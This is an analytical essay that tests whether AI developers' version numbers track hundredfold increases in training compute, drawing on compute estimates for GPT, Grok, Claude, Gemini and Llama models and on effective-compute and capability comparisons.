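OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, on 23 April 2026. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had said he thought of Spud "as a new base, as a new pre-train", with about two years of research behind it (quoted in Thompson). At the launch he called it "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) confirms that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. OpenAI crawled the web for training data until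 December 2025 and collected the latest data in February 2026.

As a half step up from GPT-5, GPT-5.5 would need ten times the training compute, or 5e26 FLOP. Counting from GPT-4, it would need 2.1e28 FLOP, which was out of reach. The best lead on the hardware is a set of second-hand notes by bayesiansapien (2026). According to these notes, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and used GB200s only for reinforcement learning.

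If that is true, and if Brockman is right that Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, then GPT-5.5 was pre-trained on at most 100,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 145 days to reach 5e26 FLOP, or 72 days with 8-bit numbers. Thompson says Spud finished training in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5's release, so there was enough time. A smaller run is just as plausible. Training on 50,000 H100s for 90 days would use 1.6e26 FLOP, about three times GPT-5's total.

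Clark's words make a tenfold increase over GPT-5 less likely. If GPT-5.5 had used 5e26 FLOP and Astra 8e26, Astra's run would have been only 1.6 times larger, which "by far" would not normally describe. Either GPT-5.5 used less compute or Astra was at the upper end of its range. GPT-5.5 probably used between 1.5e26 and 4e26 FLOP, three to eight times GPT-5's total, which justifies a version-number step of 0.24 to 0.45. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

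Higher prices are weak evidence of a larger model. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice as much as for GPT-5.4, according to bayesiansapien. OpenAI lists Astra at $10 and $50. But prices also depend on demand, competition and the efficiency of the chips that serve the model, and GPT-4.5 cost far more than either model.

Even if compute grew tenfold, the ".5" is probably a coincidence. OpenAI went straight from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 came seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and took the next number. Under the rule, a step of 0.1 corresponds to 1.6 times as much compute, which is very little for a new base model that OpenAI had spent so long preparing.

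### Tenth steps and new base models

OpenAI had already used a decimal version number for GPT-4.1, and it did the same for most of its main models after GPT-5. The dates in this table come from Thompson, except the GPT-6.2 date, which is the day Epoch published its test of the model. The last column is based on OpenAI's statements and some inference.

| Model | Date | Step from the model before | Compute ratio under the rule | New base model? |
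|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Probably |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 0.4 | 6.3 | Yes |
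| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November 2026 | 0.2 | 2.5 | Probably not |

The inference rests on a sentence in each of the EU filings, where OpenAI writes that its disclosures about training data apply to the named model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 each began a lifecycle, the models between them are probably updates that share a base. But OpenAI doesn't define "model lifecycle", and it may have filed separately for some of the models in between.

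OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) contains the same statement that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one. It also says the web crawl ran until August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, so at least some of the data was probably too recent for GPT-5. But bayesiansapien calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first new pre-train since GPT-4.5, which contradicts the summary on a plain reading. OpenAI is in a much better position to know, though its wording might still allow for a model built on an unreleased base if the company counts only released models as "prior".

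A version step of 0.1 can bring a new base model or none, and the size of the step doesn't show which. The compute estimates can't settle it either, because the 1.6-fold increase that the rule implies for each step is well within their error. The six steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 are easier to test together. They imply a 16-fold increase, to about 8e26 FLOP, which matches the central estimate for Astra. If Astra's run was the largest by far, GPT-5.6 must have used much less compute than the rule implies.

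GPT-6.2 would have needed 2.5 times Astra's compute, or about 2e27 FLOP. A new run of that size would take seven and a half months on 100,000 GB200s at 40% utilisation, but Epoch had tested the finished model within 75 days of GPT-6's release. OpenAI could have started the run before that release, or cut the time to about eight weeks by using the 400,000 GPUs that Huang mentioned. Thompson also lists a second internal project, Bel, as the expected source of a later GPT-6 model, and the separate codename might mean separate pre-training.

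The simpler explanation is that OpenAI did more reinforcement learning on Astra's existing base. Running this on the whole cluster for all 75 days, at 10% utilisation, would have added about 1.6e26 FLOP, a fifth of Astra's estimated total. Under the rule, that is enough for a step of 0.04.

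## Grok, Claude, Gemini and Llama: the same test on other developers

OpenAI's staff described the hundredfold convention as their own habit. xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't appear to have adopted it publicly, but people read their version numbers the same way, expecting Claude 4, for example, to have used a hundred times the compute of Claude 3. The table below applies the formula to their models. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP. A negative number in the fourth column means compute fell.

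| Step | Ratio under the rule | Estimated ratio | Step that the estimate justifies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 to Grok-2 | 100 | About 10 | 0.5 | Rough guess for Grok-1 |
| Grok-2 to Grok-3 | 100 | 15 | 0.59 | "Confident" for both |
| Grok-3 to Grok 4 | 100 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 0.02 to 0.13 | Low for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.5 | 10 | 0.1 to 1.4 | −0.5 to 0.07 | Illustration only |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 9 | 0.48 | "Speculative" for both |
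| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | 0.9 | −0.02 | "Speculative" and "Likely" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.07 | "Speculative" for both |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 100 | No estimate | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0.3 | −0.25 | "Speculative" for both |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 | 1,000 | No estimate | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 4 | 100,000 | No estimate | – | – |
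| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 100 | 7.5 | 0.44 | High |
| Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Behemoth | 63 | 1.4 | 0.07 | High, but preliminary for Behemoth |

No full step in the table comes near a hundredfold increase. The largest, from Grok-2 to Grok-3, is about the size of OpenAI's half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

### Grok: about ten times per number, then much less

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the best test outside OpenAI, because it talked fairly openly about its training runs. Epoch puts Grok-2, from August 2024, at 3.0e25 FLOP and Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6e26. Grok-3 was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. The increase of about 15 times would justify the name Grok-2.6.

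The two estimates are less independent than their "Confident" labels suggest. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch relied on xAI's statements that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. The ratio between the estimates therefore mostly repeats xAI's own claim. Musk gave a lower number in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, where he wrote that pre-training had finished "with 10X more compute than Grok 2".

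xAI trained Grok-3 on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take 90 days to reach 3.1e26 FLOP (10 times Grok-2's total) and 134 days to reach Epoch's figure of 4.6e26, so either run could have fit into the six months between the Grok-2 and Grok-3 releases. A hundredfold increase would have taken too long, because even if Grok-2 used only as much compute as GPT-4, Grok-3 would have needed 2.1e27 FLOP, or about 20 months on the same cluster.

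Grok-1 is harder to place. xAI announced it on 3 November 2023 after about two months of training, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. The company later published the model itself, which has 314 billion parameters, about a quarter of them active for any token, but it never gave the number of training tokens. If xAI used 20 tokens for each of the 314 billion parameters, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla, it trained on 6.3 trillion tokens:

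6 × 7.9e10 × 6.3e12 ≈ 3.0e24 FLOP

Grok-2 then used about ten times as much. The token count is a guess, and anything from 2 to 12 trillion seems possible, which puts the ratio between 5 and 31. To get a ratio of 100, xAI would have had to train Grok-1 on only about 0.6 trillion tokens, less than half of what DeepMind gave the much smaller Chinchilla. (xAI also released a Grok-1.5 in between, for which there is no good estimate.)

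With Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI shifted its focus from scaling up pre-training, as it had for Grok 3, to scaling up reinforcement learning. According to the launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, with more than ten times the compute it had used for this before. This required many more problems with checkable answers, so xAI expanded its collection from mostly mathematics and programming to many other fields.

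At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, making "100 times more training than Grok 2" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). But the second tenfold increase seems to apply only to reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Grok 3 for reinforcement learning, and a slide at the launch showed the same amount of pre-training for both models.

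A tenfold increase in one phase can be a small increase in the total. Suppose that reinforcement learning took as many FLOP as pre-training in Grok 4, and a tenth as many in Grok 3. With pre-training set to 1, the ratio of the totals is

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.8

"Pretraining scale" may also mean that reinforcement learning and pre-training took equal time on the chips. If utilisation was 10% for reinforcement learning and 40% for pre-training, equal time adds only a quarter to the FLOP count, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

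Epoch AI's total of about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 gives an even lower ratio, at 1.1 times Grok-3. That total doesn't quite match Epoch's analysis of Grok 4's electricity and water use, in which it estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. This works out to 3.5e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and reaches 5e26 only at 56%, which is unusually high for a large run. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both figures are quite uncertain. For the hundredfold rule to hold, the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 50.

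If training compute grew 100-fold with each whole version number, Grok 4 would have used 10,000 times as much as Grok 2. Musk claimed 100 times as much, and Epoch's figures give 17, so neither fits the rule. If xAI had a convention in mind, Musk's claim suggests it was ten times per whole number.

### Grok 4.5, 4.7 and the unreleased Grok 5

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, has a second set of numbers for its base models. Buntz mentions a forthcoming "Version 7 foundation model" at the time of the Grok 4 launch. A year later, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), a model called v8-small was running Grok on X, and Musk announced that Grok 4.5 would use the company's V9 foundation model. The base model went up by at least two whole numbers while the product went up by half of one.

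V9 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as v8-small. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion, so Grok 4.5 is half the size of the model it replaced at the top of the range. It could still have used more compute if xAI trained it on far more data. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes the company as saying it used "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs". These are about as fast with 16-bit numbers as the GB200s that OpenAI used for GPT-6. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of them would perform 5e25 operations in 30 days, and 90,000 would perform 7e26 in 90 days, which is between a tenth of Grok 4's compute and 1.4 times as much. The rule requires ten times Grok 4's compute, which would have taken 90,000 GPUs 21 months.

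The step from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 may be the only one here that fits the rule well. SpaceXAI says in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that the model has "a new, larger base model" and a longer reinforcement learning run, but gives no compute figure. Jin (2026), in *По всем параметрам лучше Grok 4.6*, puts it at 2.1 trillion parameters. If Grok 4.6 used the same V9 base as Grok 4.5, the parameter count grew 1.4-fold. Compute then grew 1.4-fold if the amount of data stayed the same, or about twofold if the data grew in proportion. The rule predicts 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence, though, because SpaceXAI hasn't published the active parameters or token count of either model, and almost any modest update would pass such a test. The company charges the same price for both models, so the price doesn't reflect the larger base.

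Grok 5 hadn't come out by early December 2026, although Musk had planned it for the first quarter. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 traces his statements about it in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In November 2025 he described a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and 4. In April 2026 he said the company was training seven models at once on its second big cluster, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he hasn't said which of them will become Grok 5.

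If the company increases data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. The 6-trillion-parameter model would then use 4 times Grok 4's compute and the 10-trillion-parameter model 11 times, assuming the share of active parameters stays the same. Those increases would justify version steps of 0.3 and 0.5, while a full step would require about 30 trillion parameters. Either model could apparently be called Grok 5, even though the larger would use nearly three times the compute of the smaller under these assumptions, so the number 5 doesn't seem to stand for a particular amount of compute.

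### Several sizes under one number

Comparing Grok models is fairly simple because xAI has usually had one main model at a time. Most other developers release several sizes under the same number. Meta's Llama 3 family shows how much this matters, because Meta published the parameters and token counts. Epoch gives the following totals for three of its models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the smallest |
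|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2e23 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3e24 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 53 |

The names give the number of parameters in billions. Under the rule, a 53-fold increase in compute would justify a version step of 0.86, so the gap within this one generation is nearly as large as the gap the rule sets between one generation and the next. A reader can usually find a hundredfold step, or no step at all, by choosing which sizes to compare.

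Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4e23 FLOP. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters but used 7.5 times as much compute, entirely because Meta trained it on more data. Between the largest models of each generation, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, compute grew 45 times, the closest any developer in this comparison came to a hundredfold step. Most of the difference between 7.5 and 45 comes from Meta adding a larger model size.

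Both comparisons are valid. Comparing the largest models shows how much a company scaled up its training runs, and comparing models in the same size tier shows what changed for a customer who kept buying the same kind of product. But it is a mistake to compare a large model from one generation with a medium one from the next and attribute the difference to the version number.

Llama 4 has the same problem. Its largest model, Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch entered 5.2e25 FLOP for it. Meta gave figures of 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

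6 × 2.88e11 × 3e13 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

Llama 4 Behemoth used 1.4 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, because the tokens nearly doubled while the active parameters fell by almost a third. The rule predicts 63 times as much for a version step of 0.9. Because Meta published the parameter and token counts for both models, this is the strongest single piece of evidence against the rule outside OpenAI. The Llama 4 models that people could download are even further from the rule. Scout, which had the larger training run of the two, has 17 billion active parameters and used about 40 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.1e24 FLOP, or about a ninth of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

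Behemoth also shows that using the most compute doesn't guarantee the best model. Epoch AI cites it as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating rivals on benchmarks. The ratio in Epoch's own table is 2.5, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

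### Claude: a generation label across several sizes

Anthropic has long sold Claude in three sizes. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* lists them as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from the smallest and cheapest to the largest and most expensive. In 2026, Anthropic added a more powerful model, Fable, above Opus.

For the Opus tier, Epoch estimates 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4, a ninefold increase for a full version step. Both estimates are weak. Epoch based the first on test scores and the second on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's likely compute, assuming that Opus 4 used more because it is larger and newer. Epoch considers anything from 5e25 to 2e26 probable for Opus 4, which would put the ratio between about 3 and 12. Even if Opus 4 was at the top of this range and the Claude 3 Opus estimate was five times too high, at the edge of the error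 that Epoch found for estimates from test scores, the ratio would be only about 60.

Training compute seems to have hardly changed across three Sonnet releases. Epoch estimates 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.4e25 for 3.7 Sonnet and 5.0e25 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's statements about cost give the first two figures some support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch reports similar comments from the company about 3.7. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP, which puts both estimates at or near the top of the range.

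Epoch's range for 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, includes the 2.5-fold increase over 3.5 Sonnet that the rule predicts, so we can't rule out a small increase. Anthropic emphasised that 3.7 Sonnet was a "hybrid reasoning model", which could answer at once or think step by step first. This new ability explains the higher version number more easily than a larger training run does. The half step from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 is a better test, because the rule predicts a tenfold increase. Epoch estimates a 1.4-fold increase, though it has little evidence about Sonnet 4 beyond the possibility that Anthropic scaled it up from 3.5.

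If we mix the tiers, we can get almost any answer from the same estimates:

| Comparison | Same tier? | Ratio under the rule | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | No | 4 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 4 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 100 | 9 |

Almost all of the first row's apparent fit with the hundredfold convention comes from moving up a tier, from Sonnet to Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is easy to compare with Opus 4 because it was Anthropic's best model until Opus 4 came out. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4, and Epoch's estimates for those two differ by a factor of three.

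Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a definition of its version numbers, but its naming since the start of Claude 5 suggests that the whole number labels a product generation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) counts Opus 5 as the fourth Claude 5 model in less than two months. Willison links to a guide from that launch with "Claude 5 generation models" in its title. These models differ in capability and price, and two of them, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safety measures.

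Opus moved from 4.8 to 5 about two months after the previous update, which 9to5Mac points out was Anthropic's normal schedule. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Haiku seems to have gone straight from 4.5 to 5.5, probably to match the new Sonnet and Opus models. Under the rule, Haiku's jump would mean that Anthropic's cheapest model took a hundred times more compute to train than its predecessor, which is very hard to believe.

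There is no public compute estimate for Opus 5, Fable 5 or the models after them. Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity cover whole companies, not individual models. The rule would require Opus 5 to use a hundred times Epoch's figure for Opus 4, or 1.5e28 FLOP, which would take 400,000 GB200s 14 months at 40% utilisation. Anthropic released Opus 5 about 14 months after Opus 4, so it would have needed a cluster of that size for that whole period, with no time left for post-training. If Opus 4 used only 5e25 FLOP, the requirement falls to 5e27, still about six times the central estimate for GPT-6.

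Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs less per token than Opus 5 and uses fewer tokens per task. A tenfold increase in training compute, split evenly between parameters and data, would have made the model about three times larger and more expensive to run. Anthropic could have offset that cost with better chips or accepted a lower profit margin, but it seems more likely that Opus 5.5 had a smaller increase in compute or used the same base model with more post-training.

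### Gemini: a half step down in compute

Google's Gemini models also come in tiers, and the best-known comparison is between models from different tiers. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took 5.0e25 FLOP to train, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, from two months later, took 1.6e25, about two thirds less. Pro was the middle tier, and Google never released a Gemini 1.5 Ultra. Gemini 1.5 Pro should be compared with Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Epoch's list has no figure for that model. Compute may well have risen from 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro.

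Training compute probably did fall from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro, although the estimates are poor. Epoch combined test scores with guesses about Google's hardware for Ultra, and used test scores alone for 1.5 Pro. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Gemini 1 used roughly the same compute as the rumoured figure for GPT-4, "maybe slightly more". If that means 2.5e25 FLOP, the fall was only about a third, which is within the average error of an estimate from test scores. But Google said in its technical report on Gemini 1.5 that 1.5 Pro performed at a similar level to 1.0 Ultra and needed significantly less compute to train. Google apparently raised the version number for a better design, with a mixture of experts and a much longer context window, rather than for a larger training run.

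Hassabis also said more clearly than anyone else at these companies how much compute should grow between generations. Asked why Google hadn't immediately made Gemini ten times bigger, he said that a tenfold increase was "probably about the maximum" from one "era" to the next. A single data centre holds only so many chips, he explained, and training across several is difficult. He also said that researchers have to adjust the training recipe at each new scale, and that predictions extended over several orders of magnitude sometimes fail, so researchers use runs at intermediate sizes to find what to correct.

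Hassabis was talking about engineering and didn't tie an "era" to a version number. But if Google treats each whole number as one era, his limit implies at most a tenfold increase in compute per number. That would match the other full steps fairly well, which were about 10 and 15 times for the early Groks, 9 for Claude Opus, and 7.5 for Llama models of the same size. OpenAI's first three full steps were larger, at about 23, 165 and 67 times, partly because the company started from a very small model.

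Epoch says only that Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro each probably used more than 1e25 FLOP of training compute. There is no usable figure for Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 either. Google trains on its own chips and rarely says how many it used for a model, so outsiders can't easily make the hardware estimate that was possible for GPT-6.

The missing compute figure for Gemini 4 hardly matters, because the rule requires 100,000 times as much compute as Gemini 1.5 Pro, or 1.6e30 FLOP. A cluster of 400,000 GB200s would need more than 120 years to perform that much computation.

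### What "4" means at different companies

The training compute of one developer's model 4 is almost no guide to that of another's. The table below puts the largest models with usable compute estimates on a common scale, where GPT-4 is 4.0 and each increase of 1 represents 100 times more compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Number on the GPT-4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | 3.9 |
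| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6e25 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 4.0 |
| Grok-2 | 3.0e25 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5e25 | 4.2 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 4.4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 4.7 |

These models have version numbers from 1 to 5, but all of them fall between 3.9 and 4.7 on the common scale, and their order on it has little to do with their version numbers. Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute as GPT-5, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about as much as GPT-5. The flagship models numbered 4 range from 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 5e26 for Grok 4, a factor of 24. Grok-3 used about 1,500 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok-2 used about 16,000 times as much as GPT-2.

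A low version number from a company that started late doesn't mean a small model, mainly because each company started counting at 1 with its own first model. OpenAI did so in 2018, using eight graphics chips. xAI and Google did so in late 2023, when a company had to start near GPT-4's scale to compete.

Test scores lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)*, an updated version of Grok-2 scores 130, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite their different version numbers. In Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, that model scores 138, slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 at 136, although its version number is 1.5 lower.

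## Whether the numbers follow effective compute, capability or time

GPT-5 used only about 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI gave it the next whole number. The number might instead follow effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in methods. It might also follow how capable the finished model is, or how long it has been since the last whole number.

### Effective compute

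Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that this gain is a factor of about three per year. OpenAI released GPT-5 2.4 years after GPT-4, so the increase in effective compute was

2.4 × 3^2.4 ≈ 2.4 × 14 ≈ 34

The compute ratio and the number of years both happen to be 2.4. A 34-fold increase in effective compute would correspond to the name GPT-4.8 and a step of 0.77, which is much closer to a full step than the 0.19 for raw compute.

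The answer depends a lot on the yearly rate, and estimates of it vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at a factor of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used groups of Llama models with the same training recipe to measure how much extra compute raises capability, and credited the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. Their estimate was a factor of 6, but it ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama models they used.

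Two other estimates are further apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives a rate of about 2.2 from the small experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute. That rate probably overstates the gains of a company at the frontier, because developers catching up can train on existing models' output.

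| Gain per year | Basis | Effective compute, GPT-5 ÷ GPT-4 | Step under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% interval for the 2024 estimate | 6 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | Small experiments | 16 | 0.61 |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate | 34 | 0.77 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 180 | 1.12 |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's article | 600 | 1.39 |
| 60 | MIRI | 44,000 | 2.32 |

A rate of 4.7 would make GPT-5 exactly a hundredfold step. Epoch's article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says these numbers might change from one day to the next.

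A general yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also not apply to GPT models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. Every GPT model is a transformer, so that switch can't have contributed to any step in the series. Most of the remaining gains came from the better balance of parameters and data that DeepMind published in 2022, and GPT-4 already had plenty of data for its size. On this evidence, very little of the measured progress could have contributed to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP and didn't test better data or post-training, which may account for most of the recent gains.

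### Reasoning training and double counting

Multiplying in the tenfold gain that Epoch estimated for reasoning models would raise the 34-fold increase to 340-fold. This wouldn't count the same progress twice with the 2024 rate, because the 2024 paper covered only pre-training.

The tenfold gain is still too large for this purpose, because training accounts for a factor of only about 3.2 and longer thinking for the rest. Epoch AI also measured the gain relative to the compute of the underlying non-reasoning model, while GPT-5's total of 5e25 FLOP already includes reinforcement learning. The comparable figure for GPT-5 is pre-training alone, perhaps 3.5e25 FLOP, or 1.7 times GPT-4's total:

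1.7 × 14 × 3.2 ≈ 75

This is probably the fairest version of the calculation, and it justifies a step of 0.94. It has large errors in both directions. For example, Epoch warns that its method ignores other improvements between the GPT models it used, which may make the gain from reasoning look too small.

Adding the reasoning gain to the higher yearly rates would count some of it twice, because the 2025 estimate of 6 already relies partly on the scores of reasoning models and Epoch's best guess of 10 explicitly covers post-training. Multiplying that guess by another ten for reasoning would make GPT-5 a 6,000-fold step.

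If reasoning training is left out, GPT-4.5 can rank above GPT-5 in effective compute, contrary to their version numbers. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and methods improved threefold per year, GPT-4.5's effective compute was 86 times GPT-4's, compared with 34 times for GPT-5. Reasoning training would have to multiply GPT-5's effective compute by at least 2.5 to put it ahead.

### A multiplier that can fit any name

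Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts a GPT generation as 500 times more effective compute rather than 100 times more raw compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this some support for the early models. It estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 320 to 1,000 per generation. For GPT-5 to fit Todd's figure, methods would have had to improve about ninefold per year, which is close to the best guess in Epoch's article.

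Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, so someone who wants GPT-5 to count as a full step can choose a rate of 5 and a target of 100, or a rate of 9 and a target of 500. If OpenAI had called the model GPT-6, someone could have used MIRI's rate to justify that name too.

A stricter test is to assume that methods improved at the same rate throughout. If they improved threefold per year, effective compute grew about 1,450-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 34-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The growth factor for raw compute was 28 times larger in the first step, which also took longer, so at any constant rate of improvement the growth factor for effective compute is at least 28 times larger too. For the steps to be equal, methods that improved threefold per year before GPT-4 would have had to improve about 14-fold per year after it. That is possible, since reasoning training was a big advance, but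 we would be choosing the rate to make the steps equal.

OpenAI may well use effective compute internally, as Mark Chen's remarks about GPT-4.5 suggest. The company has the small-scale experiments needed to measure it. Outsiders, however, can use effective compute to explain a model's name only after they know the name.

### Capability from one generation to the next

Epoch AI compared GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 with GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4. It looked at the percentage points each new model gained on benchmarks that people in AI often cited at the time, especially ones where the older model had struggled. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored much higher than their predecessors.

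The comparison uses different tests for each step because hardly any test works for all three models. By the time GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and o4-mini had scored 99% on the HumanEval programming problems. Epoch also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4 and used scores from the June 2023 and April 2024 versions instead, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller. Epoch calls the choice of tests subjective and notes that a gain of one percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

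The selection of tests is a bigger limitation. If a test is hard for the old model and famous a few years later, the new model will probably do much better on it. This method can show that both generations were real improvements, but not that the two steps were the same size.

Ho and colleagues put models on a common scale instead. They fitted a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, in which a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, through other models that share tests with each of them. The last column below gives their results, rescaled so that GPT-4 is 4.0 and GPT-5 is 5.0.

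| Model | Capability score | Implied version number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 4.5 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 4.6 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 5.0 |

GPT-4.5 is almost exactly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the capability scale. Numbering by time would have made it 4.8, because it came out almost two years into the 2.4-year gap between them. Raw compute and the simplest version of effective compute would both put it above GPT-5. This is the best single piece of evidence that the numbers follow capability, although the match is partly luck, since OpenAI named GPT-4.5 before GPT-5 was finished. OpenAI also didn't give a GPT number to every model that was capable enough for one. In the o-series, for example, o1 was more capable than GPT-4.5 on this scale and came out first.

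### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most popular measure for long-term comparisons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

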